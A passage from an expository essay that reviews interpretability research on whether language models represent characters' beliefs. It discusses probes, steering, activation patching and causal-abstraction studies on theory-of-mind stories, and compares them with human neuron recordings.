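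0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.03 ≈ 0.83

The protagonist label depends on two pieces of information and the oracle label depends on only one of them, so the protagonist label should be harder to recover whether or not the model represents beliefs.

In the early layers, the probes for the protagonist label did worse than chance. Bortoletto and colleagues found the same when they reproduced the earlier study, and reported that Zhu and colleagues had raised all such scores to 50%. They attributed the low scores to overfitting, in which a probe learns accidental features of its training texts. The split between training and test sets may also have contributed. Suppose the first three rows of the truth table for Noor's story are in the training set and the fourth is in the test set. A probe that can only add would learn that a statement is less likely to be true if Noor misses the swap, and also less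 likely if it describes the old state. It would then confidently classify the fourth row as false, although it is true. If the researchers divided the versions of a story this way, poor scores in the early layers would be a sign that the model had not yet combined the cue with the statement.

The probes for the largest model had up to 16,385 adjustable numbers, enough to find a pattern in almost anything. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore ran two controls. In one, they shuffled the labels at random to break any real connection with the texts, then trained the probes again. Accuracy fell to chance. This is only limited reassurance, because a probe that had memorized random labels for its training texts would still score at chance on new ones. The control tasks for probes that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 avoid this problem by giving each word a fixed random label, so that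 a probe that has memorized the words also succeeds on new sentences.

In the other, more informative control, Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and kept only the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000. The probes generally recovered most of their original accuracy from far fewer numbers, so they were not relying on thousands of tiny accidental patterns. This also makes it less likely that the protagonist label is one of the faint by-products discussed on LessWrong, although 1,000 components could still include some faint signals.

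Bortoletto and colleagues concluded that the models' representations of belief are structured rather than spurious. The controls support this if "structured" means that the probe has found a real regularity in the model. But a model that only combines "not" with the statement could pass the same controls. Shuffling the labels would reduce the probe to chance because the shuffled labels would no longer match that combination, and reducing the activations to their main components would preserve the combination if it was prominent enough. The controls can detect a probe that memorizes, but they can't show whether the model is reading cues.

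The last set of tests changed the prompt in four ways:

- ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) before the statement
- a second statement, taken from an unrelated story
- a note that the statement refers to the end of the story
- a sentence giving the character's initial belief, for example that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk

None of these affects what Noor believes at the end, yet accuracy on the protagonist label generally fell with the first three and rose with the fourth. Accuracy on the oracle label stayed at about 95% or higher. Bortoletto and colleagues describe the representations of others' beliefs as brittle.

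Brittleness is ambiguous evidence, because a superficial rule should be easy to disrupt but a poor mindreader could be distracted just as easily. The improvement with the fourth prompt is equally ambiguous. Stating Noor's initial belief indicates which kind of milk belongs to the old state, which would help a model that combines cues as much as one that represents beliefs.

All these models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the accuracy figures may be a poor guide to a model released this year. The problem with the labels comes from the stories, so the same question about Noor would remain even if a probe scored 100% on a current model.

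### Doors in a grid world

Perhaps the difficulty comes from telling the model in words what each character perceives. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, tested models that take video as well as text. Each of the 1,296 short animations in their dataset, GridToM, shows two colored triangles moving around a grid with three rooms and is paired with a text.

In a typical animation, the white triangle enters the red room and shuts the door while the yellow triangle watches. The yellow triangle then goes into the green room and either leaves its door open or closes it. Finally, the white triangle moves to the purple room. The yellow triangle believes the white one is in the purple room if the green door is open, and in the red room if it is closed.

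The cue is now a door that the model can see. But the accompanying text also states whether the yellow triangle can see everything outside the green room or nothing there. When the models received both video and text, they could have ignored the door and relied on that sentence.

Li and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of two models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes recovered the protagonist's perspective from many heads between the middle and last layers, whereas only a small group of heads had allowed this in Mistral. But the labels may explain part of the difference. For the open-door animations, the probe had to separate correct from incorrect statements about the yellow triangle's belief. For the closed-door animations, the positive example was a video from the yellow triangle's perspective, with whatever it could not see blacked out, and the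 negative example was the video showing everything. The probe could therefore partly succeed by detecting which video the model had been given. Li and colleagues also had only 148 samples, and they trained the probes on three quarters of them and checked the probes on the rest. With so many heads and so few samples, some heads could score well by luck.

The models' answers show how a simple rule can look like mindreading. With video and text together, GPT-4o answered every closed-door question about the yellow triangle's belief correctly but only 6.2% of the open-door ones. It almost always answered with the place where the yellow triangle had last seen the white one before entering the green room, whether the door was open or closed. A test of only false beliefs would have given it a perfect score. Li and colleagues suggest that models rely too heavily on patterns learned from false-belief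 tasks.

Even with better labels and no helpful text, GridToM could not separate an agent's seeing from the door being open. Its rules make perception depend on the door, so the two labels always go together, as they did in the stories about Joe's door.

### Tom, the jar and 212 neurons

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment on people. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, they recorded from 212 neurons in the frontal lobes of 11 patients as they listened to short stories. In one, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. The researchers then asked where Tom thinks the jar is. In the true-belief version, you open the jar after Tom leaves but put it back in the same place.

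Jamali and colleagues used linear classifiers, much like the probes used on language models, to decode the type of story from how the neurons fired during the question. Individually, 49 of the neurons distinguished false beliefs from true ones, and together they did so with 78% accuracy, about the same as the best head in Mistral.

Jamali and colleagues then ran controls that went further than shuffling labels. One replaced Tom with a photograph. You photograph the jar on the table and then move it to the cupboard, and the question is where the jar is in the picture. A photograph can be out of date just as a belief can, so a neuron that only registered a mismatch between past and present should respond the same way to both. The researchers applied decoders trained on Tom's beliefs to stories about physical records, some out of date and some not, and accuracy was 50%, exactly chance.

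In another control, Tom leaves but watches through the window as you move the jar. The same neurons distinguished these stories from the ordinary false-belief ones with 77% accuracy. Neurons that responded only to Tom leaving and the jar moving could not have done this, because both events happen in each version.

Similar tests would be useful for Mistral. In a matching story, a camera would film the pitcher before or after the swap, and the statement would be about what the recording shows. If a probe trained on Noor also worked for the camera, the model would probably be tracking out-of-date information of any kind, or just the word "not". If the probe failed on the camera but worked for other people, this would rule out the general rule about "not".

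Yet the behavior-reading problem remains, even for the human neurons. When Tom watches through the window, he has a line of gaze to the jar. A skeptic can therefore apply Lurz's recipe to a patient's neurons as easily as to a chimpanzee's choices, and say that the neurons distinguish cases where someone had a line of gaze to the move from cases where nobody did. On this account, photographs do not count because they have no gaze.

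Hardly anyone would conclude that the patients were only reading behavior. We have other grounds for thinking that people represent beliefs, including the way they talk about them and our own experience of doing so. The effect of new evidence can be written as

new odds = old odds × P(decoding | mindreading) / P(decoding | cue-reading)

where the odds are those of mindreading against cue-reading. If successful decoding is about equally likely on both hypotheses, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Someone who was already convinced that people mindread remains convinced, and someone who was undecided about Mistral remains undecided. The argument also protects the models from a hasty negative verdict. If a probe result that also fits cue-reading were evidence *against* mindreading, it would count against the patients too.

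In people, decoding adds detail about a capacity that researchers already accept. It can show which neurons carry the information, when they carry it, and how finely the brain separates one case from another. For example, the neurons that distinguished Tom's true and false beliefs did not distinguish the patients' own true beliefs from false ones they imagined holding. Probes can supply the same kind of detail about a network. In the studies by Zhu and Bortoletto and their colleagues, information about the protagonist's belief became readable only around the middle layers, so researchers know where to look for the step that produces it.

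Jamali and colleagues also found that the decoder distinguished true from false beliefs with 72% accuracy on trials that the patients answered correctly, but only 56% on an equal number of trials that they got wrong. The neurons' average firing did not differ between the two sets of trials, so a general lapse in attention is a less likely explanation for the drop. This result connects the neurons to the task more closely than anything in the Mistral study, where some heads carried the right information while the model usually gave the wrong answer. But it is still a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the neurons' firing to see whether the answers changed.

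## What it shows when changing an internal state changes the answer

Researchers can change a network's internal state to see whether its answers change, a step missing from the study of patients' neurons. This test is useful because a network may not use the information it carries, as Mistral's wrong answers suggested. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports something similar in a grid world, where a model that acted badly could still carry the relevant information about its own surroundings. Editing a model's written reasoning strongly redirected its choices, while editing an internal state that predicted how decisively it would act had much less effect.

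### Three tests for a representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property, and pairs each with an experiment:

- Information: the state carries information about the property. A probe should be able to predict the property on new inputs.
- Use: the system uses that information in its task. If researchers reduce the information and leave everything else in the state alone, the output should get worse.
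- Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about a particular input. If researchers find such a case and move the state toward the truth, the output should improve.

The output also has to change in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If researchers erase the information about singular and plural, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time, they have damaged something else. In the story of Noor, whose coworker swaps her oat milk for almond milk, erasing the information about her belief should make the model about equally likely to choose either milk when it answers questions about Noor. It should still answer correctly when asked which milk is in the pitcher.

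The third condition separates a false representation from a missing one. In Harding's made-up example, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has classed "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing that internal state from "verb" to "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps versions of the first two conditions but drops the third, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's successes and failures.

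### Steering Mistral

Zhu and colleagues followed their probing experiments with steering. They first picked the 16 attention heads whose probes had been most accurate. For each head, they took the probe's weights as a direction **θ** and measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. Then they asked the model a question with two possible answers, such as whether Ravi believes the branch has ripe mangoes or no ripe mangoes. While the model produced its answer, they changed each chosen head's activations to

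**a**′ = **a** + ασ**θ**

where α is again the strength of the push, and σ scales it to how much each head normally varies.

They tried four kinds of direction. The first was random, as a control. The second pointed toward "the protagonist believes this statement", and the third pointed away from "this statement is true". The fourth, taken from the probe that predicts both labels at once, pointed toward "the protagonist believes this statement, but it is untrue". The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the character sees the change, when the character misses it, and for both versions of the same story.

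| Direction | Mistral: sees | Mistral: misses | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: sees | DeepSeek: misses | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Toward "protagonist believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Toward "believed but untrue" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

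Shifting Mistral's internal state in the "believed but untrue" direction doubled its accuracy on false beliefs, while shifting it in a random direction had almost no effect, so the result depends on the direction. The "believed but untrue" shift barely changed Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (57.5% before and 57.7% after).

The protagonist direction had no clear effect on Mistral. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a much stronger signal about reality overpowered it. A simpler explanation may be that pushing toward "the protagonist believes this" favors both options equally. Pushing toward "believed but untrue" favors the old state, which is the right answer whenever the character has missed the change. Pushing away from "it is true" also works against the new state, and it raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs by 16 points, although the probe behind it had learned only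 what was true in the story and nothing about the character.

### Better tracking or a different favorite answer

The push was the same in every story, including those where the character saw everything. If the direction represented "believes falsely" and the push were strong enough, the model should have got nearly all of those stories wrong. Mistral's accuracy on them fell only from 95% to 85%, so the push must usually have been too weak to change the answer.

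Changing an internal state could correct a model's answers by shifting its preference for one answer, without improving how it tracks beliefs. Suppose a model's leaning toward "oat milk" is −4 when Noor sees the swap and −1 when she misses it, and it answers "oat milk" only if the number is above zero. It then answers "almond milk" both times. Adding 2 to each number gives −2 and +1, so both answers are now right, but the gap between the numbers is still 3. The model was already sensitive to what Noor saw, but a strong preference for naming the milk that was actually there had hidden this. If the leanings had been −1.5 and −1, adding 2 would have made the model answer "oat milk" both times.

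We can check this by using the published accuracies to calculate how often each model got both versions right, only one, or neither.

| | Both right | Only "sees" right | Only "misses" right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unsteered | 31% | 64% | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral, steered | 58% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek, unsteered | 37% | 36% | 10% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, steered | 38% | 25% | 36% | 1% |

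A model that gets only one version of a story right has usually given the same answer to both. When unsteered Mistral did this, it mostly named the real state, and steering made many of those answers depend on what the character saw. With DeepSeek, steering greatly increased the share of stories in which the model got only the false-belief version right, as we would expect if it had come to favor the old state. Its average accuracy rose from 60% to about 69%, but it got both versions right in a smaller share of stories than when steered in a random direction.

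Some of Mistral's gains were also less impressive than they look. In one story, a cat crushes Juan's tomatoes while he is away. Without steering, Mistral chose the letter for "crushed and unsuitable" but wrote next to it that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect. Steering corrected the letter, but the written belief was already right. Much the same happened in the story about Cheng's projector.

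Bortoletto and colleagues got stronger results with a different method. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for contrasting answers, then added that average to the residual stream. With Llama-2-13B-chat, the share of stories for which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%. They chose the best layer and intervention strength separately for each score, which inflates the separate true-belief and false-belief scores. But to get both versions right for 91% of stories, the model must get at least 91% of each version right with the same settings.

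This is hard to dismiss as a preference for the old state. But the added vector is the same for every story, so it contains no information about what Noor believes. The vector must be making the model rely more on something the model has already worked out from the story. The results for Llama-2-7B call for more caution. Before steering, it scored exactly 44% on every measure in all three tasks, and afterwards it got both versions right 54% of the time in all three. A likely explanation is that the model was choosing options by their position and steering changed which position it favored.

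A choice between two answers is a crude measure. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) uses a finer one. It studies small networks trained on interacting agents, where researchers can calculate exactly what the network should predict given each agent's beliefs. The researchers replaced one agent's belief with a belief from another run and compared the network's new predictions with the calculated ones. They also mixed the old and new beliefs in different proportions, and concluded that the networks had learned how predictions depend on beliefs instead of memorizing cases. A network that merely preferred one answer would be unlikely to match a whole set of calculated probabilities. The same check can't be used for the story of Noor, because nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for it.

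### From what she believes to what she does

A mindreader's belief variable should affect its predictions about actions as well as its answers about beliefs. Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found with belief questions to two other tasks. In one, predicting what the character will do, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40% when the character had missed the change, and the share of scenarios it got right in both versions rose from 26% to 33%.

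The other task describes what the character does and asks what the character must believe, without mentioning what the character saw. A direction that only tracked the sentence about seeing should have no effect here. Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 22% to 38%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%, and its both-right score, the share with both answers right, rose only from 16% to 22%. DeepSeek's both-right score rose from 31% to 37% on the first task and was essentially unchanged on the second. A preference for the old state could also carry over to new tasks, so these results are weak evidence for a shared belief variable. Bortoletto and colleagues' vector transferred better, raising Llama-2-13B-chat's both-right score from 38% to 54% for predicting actions and from 31% to 87% for inferring beliefs from actions.

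*CARD* (2026) found a much sharper divide in four models that take images as well as text. Steering along a belief direction changed their answers about what a character believed or knew, but had no measurable effect on their predictions of what the character intended to do. The researchers ruled out weak steering, an unsuitable prompt and the wrong steering position as explanations. Steering at other positions in the input changed accuracy on the intention questions by at most 0.3 percentage points. In these models, the direction is not an intervening variable in Whiten's sense, because a major response, predicting intentions, does not depend on it.

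### Erasing one property and damaging another

Even a large and well-aimed effect leaves open which property the researchers changed. Harding explains the problem with a method that trains a linear probe, erases the direction it has found, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Let **w** be a direction of length 1 for the property that researchers want to erase. Erasing it gives

**a**′ = **a** − (**w** · **a**)**w**

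Now let **u** be the direction, also of length 1, that another probe uses for a different property. After the erasure, that probe's weighted sum is

**u** · **a**′ = **u** · **a** − (**w** · **a**)(**u** · **w**)

Removing the first probe's direction, **w**, leaves the second probe's sum, **u** · **a**, unchanged for every input only if **u** · **w** = 0, meaning the two directions are at right angles. If **u** · **w** = 0.8, **w** · **a** = 3 and **u** · **a** = 2.5, the second probe's sum falls from 2.5 to 2.5 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.1, so information about the second property has nearly vanished along with the first. If the model's answers then get worse, researchers cannot tell which loss was responsible.

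Harding suggests training probes for the other properties and choosing an intervention that leaves their predictions roughly unchanged. This won't work with the stories about Noor. The labels "believes falsely" and "did not see the swap" apply to the same stories, as the two labels did with Joe's door, so **u** = **w**. A direction for "did not see the change" would therefore have produced every effect that Zhu and colleagues attributed to a direction for false belief. Patching has the same problem, because both labels change between a run in which Noor saw the swap and the matching run in which she didn't.

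The remedy is to use inputs in which one property is present without the other. When two properties always go together in a model's training data and no intervention can change one without the other, Harding allows that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the state represents. But seeing and knowing don't always go together in the text that language models learn from, which contains many examples of people learning things they did not see.

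### Telling Noor

The simplest way to separate seeing from believing is to tell Noor something. This assumes that she trusts her coworker and that nothing happens to the milk after the swap.

| Does Noor see the swap? | What does her coworker tell her? | What does she believe is in the pitcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing | Almond milk |
| Yes | "I put the oat milk back" (a lie) | Oat milk |
| No | Nothing | Oat milk |
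| No | "I swapped it for almond milk" | Almond milk |

Each belief now occurs in one story where Noor sees the swap and one where Noor doesn't. Researchers could find a direction using only the two stories in which the coworker says nothing, then apply it to the last story, where Noor missed the swap but has heard about it. If the direction represents "did not see the change", applying it moderately should make little difference, because the story already has that property. If it represents "believes falsely", the answer should change from almond milk to oat milk.

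Researchers could also patch activations from the last story into the third. Noor misses the swap in both, so if the answer changes from oat milk to almond milk, the copied state must carry something other than what she saw. It might carry only the fact that somebody spoke to her, so they could next find a direction from this pair and test it on the pair in which nobody speaks. In every test, they should also ask the model what is really in the pitcher. If that answer changes, they have altered the model's view of the milk rather than its view of Noor.

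This design would count against any account based only on lines of gaze. A skeptic could still propose that the variable tracks whether Noor "saw or was told". Adding a coworker whom she knows to be a liar would force the skeptic to add more conditions, because what Noor hears would no longer determine what she believes.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses a similar story to test models' answers. A closed box of toys is labeled as shoes, and a friend tells Jake to ignore the label because there are toys inside. The story then states that Jake believed his friend. That sentence makes the item less useful here, because a model can answer by combining two statements in the text without inferring how hearing something affects a person's beliefs.

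### Anna's blue cup

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) is the closest published study. It compares beliefs that a text states with beliefs that a model must infer from what a character saw, using short texts about painted objects. In one kind, the text states that Anna believes the cup is blue. In the other, two people paint the cup different colors, Carol sees only one of them do it, and the model has to work out which color Carol thinks the cup is. The order of events varies at random, so a model can't succeed by repeating the last color.

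The researchers searched for a small group of directions in the model's activations that controlled its answer. When they copied the activations along those directions from a text where the answer was "red" into one where it was "blue", the model answered "red". They then tested whether directions found with stated beliefs also controlled answers about inferred beliefs, and vice versa. In models without further training to follow instructions, the directions kept between 74% and 97% of their effect, while random directions had no effect. In a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, directions found with stated beliefs kept only 47% of their effect on inferred ones, while directions found with inferred beliefs kept 89% of theirs on stated ones.

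Changing which painter the character saw changed the model's answer in 99% of cases where the model had to infer the belief, but hardly ever where the text stated it. The shared directions can't simply represent "did not see the change", because they also control answers in texts where nobody sees anything.

The directions represent a color regardless of who believes it or whether it is true, so they don't stand for Anna's belief either. When Steele and colleagues changed the activations along these directions and asked for the cup's real color, the answer changed almost as easily as the answer about Anna's belief, with 89% to 95% of the effect carrying over. If they had asked only about beliefs, they could easily have mistaken the directions for a representation of belief, and a general test such as MMLU would not have exposed the mistake.

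A second group of directions, active where the model reads the question, separates belief from reality. Changing these directions makes a model that was about to give Anna's color give the real one, without bringing in a color from the other text. Steele and colleagues found this in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2, and the directions that select belief were nearly at right angles to those that select reality. So a representation of what Anna believes may consist of a stored color and a state that selects whose view to report. But the words "Anna thinks" in the question may be enough to set that state, and Steele and colleagues did not ask the models to predict what anyone would do. They take no position on whether this meets philosophers' criteria for belief.

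Their texts would need only a small change to test testimony. Ben could tell Anna that the cup is blue, without the text saying whether she believes him. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined such stories with interventions on a model's activations.

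## What tracing the whole computation shows

Steering and patching experiments like those on Noor and Anna show that an answer depends on some internal state. They reveal less about how the network gets from the story to that state, or from that state to an answer. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the whole path. If a model works out a character's belief along the way, the trace should show where it does so and what information it uses.

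### Two characters and two drinks

The researchers wrote a set of simple stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds. Some stories don't mention whether the two can see each other. Others add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's. The correct answers are then "coffee" for Bob's belief about the cup and "unknown" for Carla's belief about the bottle.

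The prompt also gives the model the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. No character in these stories has a false belief, because each container gets only one drink and a character is either right about it or has no belief.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers, answered 95% of the questions correctly without the sentences about visibility and 92% with them. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored only 35% and 9%, so the task is not trivial. For each patching experiment, the researchers used 80 pairs of stories that the larger model answered correctly.

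The researchers began with causal mediation analysis, which traces where information travels in a model. They gave the model a story about David and Carla but asked about Bob, so it answered "unknown". They then copied in activations from a run in which the story mentioned Bob, and the answer changed to "beer". Repeating this for different words and layers showed which ones the information passed through.

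Prakash and colleagues used causal abstraction to find out what the information is, which mediation analysis does not show. In this method, researchers map the variables of a proposed algorithm onto a network's activations. They give one variable the value it would have in another story and work out what the algorithm would answer. Then they run the network on the original story, but replace the activations mapped to that variable with those from the other story. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

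### Looking back for the answer

The proposed algorithm begins by numbering things in the order in which they appear. Bob is character 1, the bottle is object 1 and beer is drink 1, while Carla, the cup and coffee are character 2, object 2 and drink 2. Prakash and colleagues call these numbers ordering IDs. When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

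1. While processing the story, the model stores "character 1, object 1, drink 1" at the word "beer" and "character 2, object 2, drink 2" at the word "coffee".
2. The question brings "character 2, object 2" to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer".
3. Attention matches this pair with the pair stored at "coffee" and brings back "drink 2".
4. Attention then matches "drink 2" with the number stored at "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

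Steps 3 and 4 are both examples of what the researchers call a lookback. One copy of a piece of information, the address, sits next to something the model may need later, the payload. Another copy, the pointer, turns up at a later token. The match works through the ordinary arithmetic of attention. From the activations at the later token *t*, an attention head computes a vector **q**, and from those at each earlier token *s* it computes a vector **k**. The weight it gives to the earlier token is proportional to

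exp(**q**<sub>t</sub> · **k**<sub>s</sub> / √d)

where *d* is the length of the vectors. A pointer and its matching address give a large product. If the exponent is 5 higher for "coffee" than for "beer", "coffee" gets about 148 times the weight. This arrangement suits a model that processes the story before it reaches the question, because it can store facts with addresses and look up only the one it needs.

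In the most convincing test, Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activations from a second story into the original. The right answer to the original story is "coffee". In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea", which is drink 1. If the copied activations contain the word itself, the model should answer "tea". If they contain only "drink 1", it should answer "beer", which is drink 1 in the original story but not the right answer to either story. The model answered "beer" when the activations came from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they came from after layer 56.

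Similar experiments located the other steps.

| What the copied activations should contain | Where | Layers | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers of the characters and objects | Their names in the story | 20–34 | coffee → beer |
| The three numbers stored together | The words for the drinks | 33–38 | coffee → beer |
| The number of the right drink | The last token | 34–52 | coffee → beer |
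| The right drink itself | The last token | After 56 | coffee → tea |

In the experiment on the characters' and objects' names, the researchers had to hold the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new numbers reached both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same, as the algorithm predicts. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

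### When Bob can see Carla

The mechanism described so far accounts only for Bob's knowledge of his own actions. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model adds another lookback when a sentence says whether one character can see the other. They propose that the model creates a "visibility ID" at that sentence, and that copies of the ID serve as an address there and as a pointer at the question. To test this, they took stories in which the right answer was "unknown" and inserted activations from stories in which the character could see the other one act.

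Copying the activations at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying those at the question and answer tokens had the same effect only after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither change had this effect alone, but making both together did. We would expect this if the two places held a matching address and pointer, because replacing only one would break the match.

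The researchers do not know what this lookback retrieves. When they blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier parts of the story, the results suggested that it retrieves the number of the character being observed. When asked about Bob, the model could then also find the drink stored under Carla's number. But the researchers could not rule out other explanations with only two characters, and none of their three models consistently solved three-character stories with visibility.

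### A rule about visibility or a record of belief

A defender of behavior-reading can explain all of this with a rule that when the text says one character can observe another, the answer should include the second character's actions. The prompt practically states this rule. The lookup also need not involve belief, since the numbers stored at "beer" record who put what into which container. The same lookup could answer "What did Bob pour into the bottle?"

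A defender of mindreading can point out that the model gives different answers about the same cup depending on whose belief the question is about. Researchers can find and replace the state that causes the difference. Within these stories, that state meets Penn and Povinelli's definition of an *ms* variable, because it varies with what the character knows and the rest of the network uses it. However, it varies just as closely with the sentence about visibility.

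A test of mindreading is stronger when a character's belief can contradict the facts. CausalToM has no false beliefs, but BigToM, the source of the story about Noor, does. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the model follows the same steps on BigToM, in similar layers. Copying activations at the sentence about what the character noticed switched the model's answer between the old state and the new one. But the directions that carried the information differed between the two sets of stories. If the model had a common code for what people know, we would expect at least some of these directions to be the same.

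Neither side's case depends on the ordering IDs, the binding of characters to objects, or the retrieval of the final word. Earlier research on how models keep track of things and their properties also found ordering IDs, so they are probably general machinery. The dispute is therefore about the visibility lookback, which is also the part the researchers understand least.

The model also stores what happened and who could see whom, and combines them when the question arrives. It doesn't seem to keep a finished list of Bob's beliefs. This doesn't refute mindreading, since a person might also work out what Bob believes only when asked. But CausalToM uses only one kind of cue and one kind of question, and a shared variable then has no advantage over a direct rule, based on the earlier count of links.

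### What Amy thinks Ben thinks

In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that many questions about nested beliefs require only a rule about visibility. One example is the question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the last move together, the answer is where the cake was moved to, and nobody has to consider the layers separately.

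The researchers measure this with what they call effective order. They shorten the question to what Amy thinks, then to what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on up to the full question. For each version *j*, they find the latest event that settles it, *s<sub>j</sub>*. A question with *k* layers has the effective order

r = |{s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>k</sub>}|

which is the number of different events on the list. It is 1 if everyone watched the last move together, and 4 if a different event settles each version. In Hi-ToM, an earlier test, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions had an effective order of 4.

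HopToM, a new test by You et al., has main questions that all have full effective order. When answering directly, four leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on one-layer questions but 20% on four-layer ones. With extended reasoning, they averaged 60.5% on four-layer questions. Twenty people, who could not reread the stories, got 6.7% of the four-layer questions right, so failing these questions is weak evidence that someone can't read minds.

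Even these questions sometimes allow shortcuts. The right answer may happen to match the cake's real location, the place where the first or last person named thinks it is, or the answer to a shortened version of the question. On questions with at least two layers, Gemma 4 31B scored 64% when such a shortcut worked and 10% when none did. Qwen3-32B scored 56% and 10%.

To find out what these two models relied on, You et al. blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the story at a time. They then measured how far the log-probability of the model's answer fell, in nats. A fall of 12 nats makes an answer about 160,000 times less probable.

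| Answers examined | Paragraph blocked | Gemma | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The one that settles the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | One that settles a shortened version | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, but right for a shortened version | The one that settles that version | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Wrong, but right for a shortened version | The one that settles the full question | 0.01 | 0.13 |

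On four-layer questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's were correct answers to a shortened version of the question. In these cases, the models had used evidence for that easier question.

The large effects for correct answers do not count against mindreading. The deciding paragraph contains the answer, so even a perfect mindreader would need it. Earlier paragraphs may also have affected the activations at that paragraph before the question began. The errors are more revealing, because a model that follows simple cues would often stop at a shallower layer. But a mindreader that lost track of a layer would make the same mistake.

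You et al. also patched activations between pairs of three-layer questions that differed in one name. Information about the changed name mostly went directly to the last token rather than passing through the other names, as it might if the model built up the nested belief one person at a time. It arrived at similar depths whichever of the three names had changed. Information about characters and objects reaches the last token in a similar way in CausalToM. You et al. caution, however, that their result does not rule out nested representations.

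The models do better when they don't have to combine the layers of belief themselves. The researchers had them convert each story into records of who had access to which information and who knew about that access, and an ordinary program then answered the questions from those records. On the questions without shortcuts, accuracy rose from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen3. So Gemma in particular can extract much of the information needed for nested beliefs, even though it rarely combines it correctly when answering directly.

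### Too many algorithms fit

A high interchange intervention accuracy is good evidence that a network uses an algorithm only if wrong algorithms would score badly. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that a complex enough map can match any network to any algorithm, but their proof doesn't show that anyone could learn a map that works on new cases. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set. Testing a map on new cases is therefore one way to guard against a meaningless match.

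Even a tiny network can fit more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function behind the "protagonist" label in Noor's story. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and then that they are not both true. Another is to check whether either "A without B" or "B without A" holds. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, each in more than one part of the network.

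They point out that researchers could accept explanations that let them predict and control a network, even if other explanations fit equally well. That would be enough for many practical purposes, but it would not establish whether a network reads minds, because mindreading and behavior-reading are rival explanations of the same answers.

Restricting the map to linear functions excludes the all-purpose maps in the 2025 proof, but not every false match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra unit that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Let the unit's activation *g* be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Let *n* be an activation that makes the next verb plural when it is above zero, and suppose it is −0.5 in both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". The activations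 (*g*, *n*) are then

man: (−1, −0.5)  woman: (1, −0.5)

Now someone copies the woman's value into the man's sentence along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two sentences differ by √2 along this direction, so the copying adds (1, 1) and gives

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

Since *n* is now above zero, the model continues with "are". It looks as if gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. This happens because the diagonal combines a direction that only registers gender with one that only affects the output.

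The researchers found such a false link between gender and verbs in a real model, Pythia-1B. They also found directions in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to represent carrying the one in addition. Copying activations along these directions changed the tens digit as expected. But removing the directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so its addition hardly depended on them.

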